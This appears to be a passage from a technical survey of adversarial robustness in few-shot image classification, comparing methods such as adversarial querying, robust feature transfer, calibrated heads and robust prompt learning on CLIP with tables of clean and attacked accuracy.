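Including the 1-shot tests, AQ had higher robust accuracy than robust transfer in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was ProtoNet on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, where AQ reached 17.69% and robust transfer 18.06%, both below chance.

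The transferred models were also much less accurate on clean images, which makes the result harder to interpret. On Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 keeps 28% of its above-chance accuracy under attack after robust transfer and 30% after AQ, so the transferred model's lower accuracy under attack mostly follows from its lower clean accuracy. ProtoNet on CIFAR-FS keeps 60% after robust transfer and only 46% after AQ. AQ has a clearer advantage with MetaOptNet on Mini-ImageNet, which keeps 20% after AQ and 8% after robust transfer. One likely reason for the low clean scores is that robust transfer attaches the head after the features are trained, whereas AQ trains the features to suit the head.

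*Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical argument that a defence learned across many small tasks should carry over to tasks drawn from new classes. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, which is false when the classes differ. But small tasks drawn from the base classes resemble those drawn from the novel classes, so the tasks may still share a distribution.

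One test of whether robustness carries over to new classes used DN4, a learner that compares local regions of a query image with regions of the support images and has no trained parameters in its head. One version of DN4 used the feature extractor from an ordinary 64-class classifier that had been adversarially trained. The other was trained on few-shot tasks with both clean and attacked queries. The attack was one-step FGSM, with budgets given as fractions of the brightness range. The largest budget, 0.01, is about 2.6/255.

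| DN4, 5-shot Mini-ImageNet | Clean | Budget 0.003 | Budget 0.007 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no tasks | 53.64% | 22.03% | 18.30% | 16.43% |
| Ordinary training on tasks | 70.84% | 17.25% | 7.23% | 5.57% |
| Adversarial training, no tasks | 52.59% | 44.59% | 35.15% | 31.93% |
| Adversarial training on tasks | 67.30% | 55.23% | 41.91% | 32.89% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on tasks helps the defence transfer to new classes, but most of the benefit seems to come from better features for DN4's head, as in the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, rather than from a more transferable defence. Training on tasks raises clean accuracy by 17 points even without adversarial training. Under attack, its advantage shrinks from 10.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget to 1.0 at the largest, where the task-trained model keeps 27% of its above-chance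 accuracy and the other model keeps 37%.

The way Li and colleagues summarise their results makes this hard to see. They combine clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R in one score,

F = (1 + β²) · C · R / (β² · C + R),

and set β to 0.5, which gives clean accuracy four times the weight of robust accuracy. At the largest budget, training on tasks raises this score from 46.56 to 55.65, although robust accuracy rises by less than a point.

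The full method adds penalties for differences between a clean image and its attacked copy, in both features and predicted class probabilities. At the largest perturbation budget, it raises accuracy under FGSM from 32.89% to 37.34%. The penalty on class probabilities alone raises it to 36.96%, and that penalty does not require training on tasks.

### Robust transfer with a better head

Subramanya and Pirsiavash argue that transferring a robust feature extractor is enough if the rest of the method is good. They train the extractor on the base classes for 250 epochs with 7-step PGD, then freeze it. They add two refinements, neither of which involves attacking images of the novel classes.

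One is weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, they keep a running average θ′ and use it for testing. After each training step,

θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ.

The average covers roughly the last thousand steps and smooths out their fluctuations.

The other refinement is a head they call the calibrated nearest centroid. Like ProtoNet's, it represents each novel class by a centre in feature space. A single support photograph may be untypical of its class, so the head moves the centre towards similar base classes, whose own centres come from hundreds of photographs each. If z is the feature vector of the support photograph and b₁, …, b_m are the m nearest base-class centres, the new centre is

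μ = (z + b₁ + … + b_m) / (m + 1).

Subramanya and Pirsiavash use m = 2. Before this step, they take the square root of every feature, which brings the features closer to a Gaussian distribution. They assign each query to the class whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the query's features.

For example, take two features instead of several hundred, and three base classes with centres at (2, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 2). The support photograph of a novel class has the features (3, 1) after the square root. The nearest base centres are (2, 2), at a distance of 1.4, and (4, 3), at 2.2. The calibrated centre is therefore

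μ = [ (3, 1) + (2, 2) + (4, 3) ] / 3 = (3, 2).

A rival novel class has a support photograph at (1, 2). Its nearest base centres are (2, 2) and (0, 2), so calibration leaves its centre at (1, 2). Suppose a query from the first class has features (3, 3). Without calibration, its cosine similarity is 0.89 to its own class and 0.95 to the rival, so the classifier wrongly chooses the rival. Calibration raises the similarity to its own class to 0.98, and the classifier chooses correctly.

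With m = 2, base classes supply two thirds of every centre. This remains true with five support photographs, because the head calibrates each one separately and then averages the results. The method therefore relies heavily on base classes that resemble the novel ones.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash compared this head with an ordinary linear head and with their own implementation of AQ. All three used an 18-layer network, and the table again gives 5-shot accuracy on clean queries and under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

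| Method | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | CUB | TieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 59.32% / 32.18% | 64.98% / 34.24% | 68.42% / 37.10% | 66.72% / 43.73% |
| Robust transfer, linear head | 61.35% / 30.63% | 62.23% / 31.60% | 69.83% / 37.06% | 68.48% / 40.30% |
| Robust transfer, calibrated head | 61.30% / 33.41% | 64.36% / 39.13% | 71.51% / 44.33% | 68.50% / 44.64% |

The calibrated head has the highest robust accuracy on every dataset. Its lead over AQ is largest on CUB, where all the classes are birds and a novel species usually has close relatives among the base classes. The lead is smallest on TieredImageNet, where the base and novel classes come from different broad categories, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap there. Both results are expected of a head that relies so heavily on the base classes.

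These scores are still below the best published results for AQ. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the AQ-trained R2-D2 of Goldblum and colleagues reached 69.25% on clean queries and 44.80% under attack, compared with 64.36% and 39.13% for the calibrated head. The papers use the same attack budget, step size and number of steps. The choice of learner may matter more than the choice between training on tasks and using transfer.

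### Which part of the recipe makes the difference

With a linear head, robust transfer stays behind AQ on Mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and TieredImageNet and ties with it on CUB, even though it already uses averaged weights. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested the refinements separately on Mini-ImageNet:

| Robust transfer, 18-layer network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 41.40% / 18.25% | 59.30% / 27.96% |
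| Calibrated head | 42.56% / 19.57% | 58.22% / 30.42% |
| Linear head, averaged weights | 42.63% / 19.56% | 61.35% / 30.63% |
| Calibrated head, averaged weights | 44.98% / 21.38% | 61.30% / 33.41% |

In the 5-shot test, plain robust transfer's accuracy under attack is 4.2 points below AQ's 32.18%. Adding either the calibrated head or weight averaging raises it by about 2.5 points, still below AQ. Adding both raises it by 5.5 points, to 1.2 points above AQ.

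Weight averaging is independent of transfer and could also be applied to AQ, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash do not report that result. Robust transfer's final lead could disappear if AQ gained as much from averaging. The choice of m = 2 may also be slightly biased, since their plot of clean accuracy against m uses test tasks. The experiment shows that robust transfer can compete with AQ, but not that training on tasks is useless.

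Robustness transfers more easily at smaller perturbation budgets. With a four-layer network on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet at 2/255, the linear head scored 38.39% on clean queries and 28.76% under attack. In the rerun by Duan and colleagues, AQ scored 34.69% and 28.08% on nominally the same test. The calibrated head scored 39.23% and 30.77%, and its robust accuracy was higher than that of any task-trained four-layer model in the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues.

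A second group reports a much larger advantage for robust transfer. The baseline in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* is ordinary adversarial training followed by ProtoNet's class centres. With a twelve-layer network on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet at 8/255, it scored 60.65% on clean queries and 47.41% under attack, compared with 64.47% and 30.80% for AQ. Goldblum and colleagues used the same type of network for MetaOptNet, but their robust transfer reached only 22.45% under the same kind of attack. The heads differ, but a 25-point gap suggests that training details or the attack also differed.

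The high scores may be too high, because PGD seems not to have found the worst perturbations. In the same experiments, R-MAML was 44.75% accurate under one-step FGSM and 45.78% under 20-step PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Subramanya and Pirsiavash did check for this problem with their own method. Raising the PGD steps from 20 to 200 changed its 5-shot accuracy only from 38.83% to 38.62%, and accuracy fell to zero as they increased the perturbation budget.

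*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2024, considers tasks that share one representation and need only a linear predictor on top of it. It proves that adversarially training the representation on diverse tasks helps make predictions robust on a new task with little data. This result does not settle the dispute either, because AQ and robust transfer both aim to learn such a representation. Dong and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. They attribute the difference in robustness to the decision boundaries, which follow visual similarity in one approach and class labels in the other.

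### Larger networks and training time

AQ failed on two very deep networks of a design called DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured:

| Network | AQ | Robust transfer, linear head | Robust transfer, calibrated head |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 56.65% / 17.77% | 57.45% / 27.89% | 58.59% / 32.24% |
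| DenseNet, 161 layers | 55.97% / 16.69% | 59.84% / 27.11% | 60.92% / 33.87% |

On both networks, AQ's robust accuracy is below chance, but its clean accuracy is only about three points lower than on the 18-layer network. A test on clean images would not reveal the failure. Subramanya and Pirsiavash ran AQ themselves and found it difficult to scale up, so settings suited to smaller networks may have caused the failure.

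The collapse does not occur in every large network. On a wide 28-layer network, AQ had slightly higher robust accuracy than the calibrated head in the 1-shot test (23.81% against 22.91%), but its clean accuracy was nine points lower (44.17% against 53.22%).

Robust transfer is simple, but it takes almost as long to train as AQ. On that 28-layer network, with four TITAN RTX graphics cards, AQ took 1.7 hours per epoch for 60 epochs, or about 100 hours, and robust transfer took 0.36 hours per epoch for 250 epochs, or about 90 hours. The saving is larger when someone needs both 1-shot and 5-shot classifiers, because researchers usually train a separate AQ model for each, while a single transferred extractor works for both.

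### A gain in clean accuracy that costs robustness

The calibrated head is a simplified form of an earlier method, Distribution Calibration, which raises clean accuracy in few-shot learning. Distribution Calibration fits a logistic regression to artificial feature vectors, as described earlier. To generate them, it uses similar base classes to estimate a covariance matrix as well as a centre for each novel class. Subramanya and Pirsiavash applied it to their robust extractor on Mini-ImageNet:

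| Head on the robust extractor | 1-shot, clean | 1-shot, attacked | 5-shot, clean | 5-shot, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.40% | 18.25% | 59.30% | 27.96% |
| Distribution Calibration | 43.72% | 14.18% | 58.04% | 13.97% |
| Linear, averaged weights | 42.63% | 19.56% | 61.35% | 30.63% |
| Distribution Calibration, averaged weights | 44.73% | 15.29% | 59.78% | 19.49% |

In the 1-shot test, Distribution Calibration raises clean accuracy by 2.3 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.1. With averaged weights, it raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.3. A researcher who tested only on clean images would miss the loss in robustness.

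All the 1-shot robust scores in the table are below chance, so the loss there matters little in practice. The 5-shot loss is more serious because, without averaged weights, Distribution Calibration cuts robust accuracy from 27.96% to 13.97%, which removes its entire margin over chance.

The important difference is probably the covariance matrix. Borrowing from the base classes cannot be the cause, because the calibrated head also borrows from them and raises robust accuracy. If two classes have Gaussian features with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression fitted to enough samples approaches the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. This is the clean optimum from the two-feature problem, which puts most of its weight on precise features that an attacker can easily reverse. The calibrated head uses only the means and does not favour precise features in this way.

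Adversarial training could in principle correct the logistic regression, but the artificial examples exist only as feature vectors, so, as Subramanya and Pirsiavash point out, there are no corresponding images to attack.

### Proving robustness with interval bounds

PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but interval bound propagation gives a lower bound. It replaces each colour value in the query image with the full range the budget allows, then computes the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. For example, if a layer computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for the correct class exceeds the highest for every other class, no permitted change to the image can alter the prediction.

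The share of queries that pass this test is the verified accuracy. It may be well below the true robust accuracy, since the method treats the inputs to each layer as if they could all take their worst values at once, which makes the ranges grow wider than necessary. This is one reason networks with ordinary adversarial training have low verified accuracy, so the bounds have to be used in training as well.

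Because robust transfer trains its extractor like any other classifier, Subramanya and Pirsiavash could simply replace PGD training with interval-bound training. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, with an 18-layer network, they obtained:

| Extractor and head | Clean | Under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-bound training, linear head | 37.01% | 26.77% | 21.79% |
| Interval-bound training, calibrated head | 37.72% | 28.12% | 23.25% |
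| PGD training, calibrated head | 48.89% | 27.16% | – |

The true robust accuracy of the model with the calibrated head therefore lies between 23.25% and 28.12%, apart from sampling error. Even the lower figure is above chance, so some robustness is certain to remain under any stronger attack on the queries. Obtaining this guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 11 points compared with PGD training, while accuracy under PGD is about the same. The guarantee assumes clean support images, and certificates against altered support sets require other methods.

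### Images from a different source

In most of these tests, the novel classes come from the same collection of photographs as the base classes. *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* reports a harder test, in which extractors trained on Mini-ImageNet classify images from CIFAR-FS, and vice versa. The two collections differ in their classes and image size.

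The paper's own method is a form of robust transfer that gives more weight to images on which the attack does most damage. It can also include an auxiliary classifier, which learns during training to tell from the feature vector whether an image has been attacked. The 5-shot results, again clean and then under PGD, were:

| Method | Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
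| AQ | 61.05% / 37.33% | 52.91% / 18.81% |
| R-MAML | 45.34% / 14.99% | 36.60% / 25.83% |
| Robust transfer | 61.53% / 46.85% | 52.56% / 35.11% |
| Robust transfer with auxiliary classifier | 61.76% / 52.72% | 53.72% / 40.40% |

Robust transfer without the auxiliary classifier is within half a point of AQ on clean images in both directions. Under attack, robust transfer leads by 9.5 points in one direction and 16.3 in the other. When AQ moves from CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet, it still classifies more than half of the clean queries correctly, but its accuracy under attack drops below chance. AQ with a twelve-layer network scored 30.80% under attack when it was trained on Mini-ImageNet itself.

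The results fit the paper's claim that training on too many tasks causes overfitting, but the doubts about its PGD attack apply here too. Both collections also consist of small photographs of everyday things, so the test provides little evidence about whether robustness carries over to X-rays or satellite images.

Other researchers have designed task-based methods to carry robustness to new domains. Kim, Ha and Hwang (2022), in *Few-shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks*, train the extractor without class labels. In the inner loop, their method adapts the extractor to two differently altered versions of the training images and attacks each version. The outer loop then trains the extractor to give the two attacked versions similar features. They report large gains over earlier adversarial meta-learning on unseen domains. A later version of the work, *Learning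 Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency*, states that earlier combinations of adversarial training and meta-learning fail to generalise to such domains. That agrees with the results for AQ and R-MAML, but the new method also uses meta-learning, so training on tasks may not be the reason the older methods failed.

Recent work on few-shot learning across domains often uses "adversarial" in a different sense. *SRasP* (2026), for instance, perturbs the style of training images to prepare a model for unfamiliar domains, not for an attacker who alters the query.

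*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) combines a change of domain with an attack, for a pretrained model that links images with text. The study tuned the model on 16 examples of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches. The paper's best method had a clean accuracy of 41.34% on ImageNet itself. On the shifted versions, it averaged 23.92% on clean images and 7.84% under attack. Chance level is close to zero with so many classes, so some robustness did carry over, but the attack still removed about two thirds of the accuracy left after the change of domain.

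## Large pretrained models adapted from a few examples

Most of the learners described so far acquired their features from a benchmark's base classes, but researchers now often start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images. They keep its weights fixed and fit a small prompt, a set of learned input vectors, to between 1 and 16 labelled examples of each class. Ordinary CLIP is nearly as fragile as the small undefended learners, and a prompt recovers only part of the accuracy lost to an attack. Accuracy under attack depends more on the image encoder, and on whether it had adversarial training, than on how the prompt is fitted.

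### From class names to a classifier

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns an image x into a vector z(x), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Its training gave matching images and phrases similar vectors. Building a classifier for cats and dogs therefore takes no photographs at all. The text encoder turns "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" into two vectors, and an image belongs to class c with probability

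p(c | x) = exp( cos(z(x), t_c) / τ ) / Σ exp( cos(z(x), t_k) / τ ),

where t_c is the text vector of class c, cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all classes k, and τ is a constant of about 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog phrase and 0.24 to the cat phrase. Dividing by τ gives 28 and 24, and a difference of 4 makes the probability of a dog 98%. The text vectors do the same job as ProtoNet's class centres, but they come from phrases instead of support photographs.

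The wording before the class name affects accuracy. Prompt learning therefore keeps the class name but replaces "a photo of a" with vectors, often 16, that gradient descent adjusts on the labelled examples. Because all classes share these vectors, inserting the name of a class without examples also produces a classifier for it.

### Why the encoder's fragility carries over

An attacker can change z(x) by changing the image, while a text prompt can change only the vectors t_c. In the example, an attack has to shift the difference between two similarities by just over 0.04 to change the answer. Better text vectors can move the boundary between the classes, but if the encoder maps an attacked dog image to where it maps ordinary cat images, no text vectors can classify both correctly. A small learner has the same problem when it fits a new head to a fragile feature extractor.

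Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, compared several prompts on an ordinary CLIP encoder. The budget was 1/255, a single brightness level per colour value and an eighth of the budget in most of the earlier tests. The figures are averages over 11 datasets, which include ImageNet, satellite images, textures, and photographs of pets, cars, flowers and aircraft:

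| Prompt on ordinary CLIP | Examples per class | Clean | Attacked (100-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written phrase | 0 | 61.91% | 4.26% |
| APT, learned text prompt | 16 | 60.73% | 6.42% |
| AdvMaPLe, learned image and text prompts | 16 | 64.24% | 32.98% |

Both prompts are learned by training on attacked images. The text prompt alone adds about two points of robust accuracy, as expected if the weakness lies in the image encoder. AdvMaPLe gains far more because it also changes how that encoder processes images. The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. AdvMaPLe adds learned vectors to this sequence and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. AdvMaPLe still loses about half of its clean accuracy under attack.

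### Attack the image, then adjust the prompt

AdvMaPLe trains only on the loss of attacked images. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, kept nearly the same prompts and changed the objective. One round of training with their method, FAP, runs as follows:

1. Insert two learned vectors into the image encoder's sequence at each of its first nine layers. A learned linear map turns them into matching vectors for the text encoder.
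2. Compute the class probabilities p(x) for a clean training image x.
3. Run two steps of PGD to find a perturbed image x̃, within the budget of 1/255, whose probabilities differ as much as possible from p(x).
4. Compute the loss −log p(y | x) + λ · [1 + cos(z(x), z(x̃))] · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̃) ).
5. Update the learned vectors and the linear map, and leave both encoders as they are.

Apart from the factor in square brackets, the loss has the same clean term and KL term as TRADES. The factor is smaller when the two image vectors differ, so training pushes the vectors apart while pulling the predictions together. Zhou and colleagues argue that without this factor, training settles on very weak perturbations from which the model learns little.

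To test such a prompt, researchers commonly split each dataset's classes into two groups. The prompt sees 16 examples of each base class and none of the novel classes, which the model must recognise by name alone. The benchmarks described earlier are easier in this respect, because every novel class there comes with a support set. Zhou and colleagues compared three objectives in this way on ordinary CLIP, and the table gives clean and then robust accuracy:

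| Training objective | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked images only | 57.96% / 30.10% | 43.73% / 19.01% |
| Clean loss and KL term | 71.20% / 37.70% | 49.52% / 21.18% |
| The same with the extra factor | 70.60% / 39.15% | 51.79% / 23.65% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining a clean loss with the KL term, which raises both clean and robust accuracy. The evidence for the extra factor is weaker. It adds 1.5 and 2.5 points of robust accuracy, but the full method reaches only 38.05% and 21.86% in the paper's main comparison, so repeated runs differ by nearly as much as the factor adds.

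Raising the weight λ from 1 to 2.5 again lowers clean accuracy on the base classes, from 71.95% to 68.44%, and raises robust accuracy, from 36.31% to 41.38%. At 3.5, both accuracies are lower than at 2.5.

Training with the KL term can also go wrong. In an earlier design, which computed the image prompt from the text prompt, the term sometimes dropped to almost zero early in training while the clean loss stayed high. Zhou and colleagues explain that the text prompt had reached a trivial solution, in which clean and attacked images get the same prediction because it hardly depends on the image. Computing the text prompt from the image prompt constrains the text prompt more and prevented the failure.

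FAP needs little data and computation. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 images from each ImageNet class, 1.25% of the dataset, and tested it on the other datasets. After 0.71 days of training on one graphics card, it scored 48.18% on clean images and 25.06% under attack. An older method with a hand-written text prompt scored 46.58% and 25.21% after training on all of ImageNet for 49.9 days. When trained on 16 images per class, the older method scored 12.97% under attack.

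### An encoder with adversarial training

The same prompt method does much better on a robust encoder. *Learning What Not to Learn* tested FAP on TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose image encoder had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The next table compares these results with those of Zhou and colleagues on ordinary CLIP. Both tests used 11 datasets, a ViT-B/32 encoder, 16 examples per base class, a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 100-step PGD attacks.

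| FAP on | Base classes, clean | Base classes, attacked | Novel classes, clean | Novel classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 70.52% | 38.05% | 49.58% | 21.86% |
| TeCoA | 72.36% | 57.27% | 56.62% | 43.34% |

With the robust encoder, the gap on the base classes shrinks from 32 points to 15, with no loss of clean accuracy, and robust accuracy on the novel classes doubles. The two groups' training details differ slightly, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of about 20 points. The most robust of these learners are therefore few-shot only in their last step, since the encoder's robustness came from a large number of adversarially perturbed images.

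### A population of perturbations

Jia and colleagues kept FAP's prompts and an ordinary CLIP encoder but changed the attack used in training. Their method, ER-APT, maintains nine perturbations of each training image instead of one. In each attack step, it

1. moves all nine in the direction that raises the loss,
2. keeps the three with the highest loss,
3. makes three new ones by adding a little random noise to those,
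4. and makes three more by mixing random pairs of them.

After the last step, the prompt is trained on the three strongest perturbations. Jia and colleagues call this a region-based method because the prompt has to withstand several points in the permitted neighbourhood instead of one.

ER-APT also adjusts the weights of the clean and KL terms after each epoch, giving more weight to the term that is falling more slowly. The weights start at 1 and 1.5. If the clean loss drops to 80% of its previous value while the KL term does not change, the weights become 0.90 and 1.65.

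With 16 examples per class, ER-APT has a clean accuracy of 66.60%, compared with FAP's 65.32%, and its robust accuracy is 1.61 points higher on average. Its lead in robust accuracy is larger in the test with base and novel classes, where it reaches 41.81% on base classes and 26.29% on novel ones, 3.8 and 4.4 points above FAP. ER-APT takes about one and a half times as long to train. The accuracy gains are small compared with the effect of a robust encoder.

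Jia and colleagues repeated the 16-shot comparison under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. ER-APT averaged 40.74% and FAP 37.45%, and ER-APT led on 10 of the 11 datasets. However, the individual scores are hard to believe. FAP scores 41.87% on ImageNet under AutoAttack but only 22.90% under PGD in another of the paper's tests at the same budget, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, ER-APT scores 27.07% under AutoAttack and 70.53% under PGD. The comparison therefore offers some evidence that ER-APT is more robust than FAP, but little evidence of how robust either method is.

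### Decoy prompts

A prompt trained on attacked images can become less robust on classes outside its training data. *Learning What Not to Learn* found that during training on Caltech101, the loss on attacked images stayed level for the base classes but kept rising for the novel classes. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, features that separate the base classes under attack but don't help identify other classes.

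It illustrates the idea with two features. In the base classes, positive examples centre on (1.5, 3) and negative ones on (−1.5, −3), with the same spread in both features. The best weights are then proportional to (1.5, 3), so the second feature counts for more. In the novel classes the second feature is reversed, so positive examples centre on (1.5, −3). Their average score is 1.5 × 1.5 − 3 × 3 = −6.75, and the classifier gets practically all of them wrong even without an attack. A classifier that used only the first feature would still get them right.

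The paper's method, ADAPT, tries to draw such shortcuts into separate decoy prompts. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Attack the training images with three steps of PGD, using the current target prompt, the one that the finished classifier will use.
2. Pick one of the decoy prompts at random. Train it to classify the attacked images correctly while making its text vectors unlike those of the hand-written phrase.
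3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images. One penalty keeps its text vectors close to the hand-written phrase, and another keeps their average at right angles to that of the decoy.

The decoys play no further part once training ends, so classification is as fast as with a single prompt. ADAPT learns text prompts only, and a variant, ADAPT-M, adds image prompts like FAP's. The main tests used the TeCoA encoder at a budget of 4/255, so the scores are not comparable with those at 1/255. The table gives clean and then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets:

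| Prompt on TeCoA | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written phrase | 44.51% / 14.62% | 42.16% / 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% / 27.40% | 30.13% / 10.96% |
| FAP | 58.00% / 27.96% | 39.77% / 16.17% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% / 27.48% | 38.98% / 15.65% |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82% / 28.52% | 41.39% / 17.76% |

On the base classes, all four learned prompts nearly double robust accuracy, and their results are within about a point of one another. This includes APT, which gained almost no robustness on ordinary CLIP.

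ADAPT is much better than APT on the novel classes, but the hand-written phrase is better than both. Only ADAPT-M clearly beats the phrase in robust accuracy, by 1.6 points, and that lead shrinks under AutoAttack. On attacked images of novel classes from the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ADAPT-M scored 13.79%, the hand-written phrase 13.18%, ADAPT 12.59%, FAP 12.19% and APT 8.56%.

ADAPT's advantage over APT may come more from the penalty that keeps the target prompt close to the hand-written phrase than from the decoys. Removing the penalty lowers robust accuracy on the novel classes from 15.65% to 12.54%, while removing the decoys lowers it only to 14.75%. The penalty may help because the hand-written phrase already works for unseen classes. The paper also proves a bound on the error for novel classes, but the bound depends on how often the hand-written phrase separates those classes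 by a large enough margin, so it does not imply that ADAPT improves on that phrase.

A larger encoder makes more difference than any of these prompts. On the same ten datasets and at the same budget, ADAPT scored 55.76% clean and 26.26% under PGD on the base classes with the ViT-B/32 version of TeCoA. With the larger ViT-L/14 version, it scored 76.28% and 61.22%, reducing the gap from 29.5 points to 15.1.

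### Whether more examples narrow the gap

*Learning What Not to Learn* also varied the number of examples, this time with examples of every class in the test. It summarises clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R by their harmonic mean,

H = 2CR / (C + R),

which lies closer to the lower of the two. ADAPT-M has the highest H at every number of examples, but the choice of method matters less than the number. With one example per class, H ranges from 17.40% for APT to 19.96% for ADAPT-M; with sixteen, from 28.39% for FAP to 30.11%. For ADAPT-M, the accuracies behind H are as follows. The robust accuracies for 4 and 16 examples follow from H and the clean accuracy:

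| Examples per class | Clean | Attacked | Gap in points | Attacked ÷ clean | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hand-written phrase) | 33.67% | 10.79% | 22.9 | 32% | 16.34% |
| 1 | 38.06% | 13.53% | 24.5 | 36% | 19.96% |
| 4 | 45.09% | about 17.1% | 28.0 | 38% | 24.78% |
| 16 | about 51.1% | about 21.3% | 29.8 | 42% | 30.11% |

More examples raise accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs, but clean accuracy gains more points, so the gap widens from 24.5 points with one example to about 30 with sixteen. Accuracy on perturbed inputs still grows as a share of clean accuracy, from 36% to 42%. Chance level hardly affects this comparison, because it averages only about 2% on these datasets. H, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, rises by half between one and sixteen examples, so a reader who saw only that score could easily conclude that the gap narrows.

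The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On ImageNet, the dataset used for TeCoA's adversarial training, 16 examples per class change little, with clean accuracy falling from 40.11% to 38.20% and robust accuracy rising from 10.14% to 12.22%. On the base classes of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, 16 examples per class raise clean accuracy from 48.19% to 76.29% and robust accuracy from 23.48% to 55.43%. Always giving the same answer would score 20% on these five classes, so robust accuracy without the examples is barely above chance. With them, the classifier keeps more than half of its above-chance accuracy under attack. Labelled examples seem to help most when the encoder's own training did not cover similar images.

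Extra examples help only if the prompt can use them. Zhou and colleagues found that on ordinary CLIP, a method with a learned image prompt and a fixed text prompt did not improve as they raised the number of examples from 1 to 16.

### Detecting faulty products

Pretrained models have also been tested on few-shot anomaly detection, in which a detector is given one to eight images of defect-free products and must then identify faulty ones, with no examples of faults. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* builds such a detector on DINOv2, an image encoder trained on photographs without labels or captions. DINOv2 had no adversarial training, and its weights stay fixed.

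The encoder cuts each image into 1,024 patches and turns each patch into a vector. The detector stores the patch vectors of the defect-free reference images. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch vector to the nearest stored vector. The image's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

PGD needs a gradient, but a slight change to the image can switch which stored patch is nearest, making the gradient unreliable. The researchers therefore trained a small network that takes a patch's vector and predicts its distance to the nearest stored patch, and they used this network's gradients for the attack. The attack raises the scores of defect-free patches and lowers those of defective ones.

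The defence has two parts, neither of which changes the encoder. The first scores eight slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median score for each patch, because a perturbation tuned to one set of patch boundaries loses some of its effect when those boundaries move. The second is a small network that maps perturbed patch vectors back towards clean ones. It is trained on the reference images and on noisy and attacked copies of them.

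The table shows AUROC (a random ranking scores 50%) with four reference images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack in the last column accounts for both parts of the defence and averages its gradients over random shifts.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Defence, clean | Defence, PGD | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
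| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence lowers scores on clean images by at most 2.4 points and brings every score under attack back above 50%. But under whichever of the two attacks hurts it more, the defended detector keeps only 36% of its above-chance performance on MVTec-AD, 30% on VisA and 21% on MPDD. Under PGD on MVTec-AD, it does better than PatchGuard, an adversarially trained detector that uses the full training set and scores 68.3%. It loses that lead under the adaptive attack, and on the other two datasets PatchGuard is at least 11 points ahead under PGD.

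More reference images do narrow the gap here, provided that the detector has a defence. On MVTec-AD, the researchers measured:

| Reference images | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Defence, clean | Defence, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 20.8% | 96.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 23.9% | 96.8% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 23.5% | 98.2% | 82.6% |

With the defence, adding reference images narrows the gap from 31 points to 16. The clean score is already close to 100% with one image, so almost all of the improvement must come from higher scores under attack. On VisA and MPDD, where clean scores have more room to rise, the gap shrinks by only 5 and 2 points respectively. Without the defence, more reference images bring no lasting gain under attack, much as more examples did not make Kumano's standard in-context learners robust.

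## Attacks on the labelled examples

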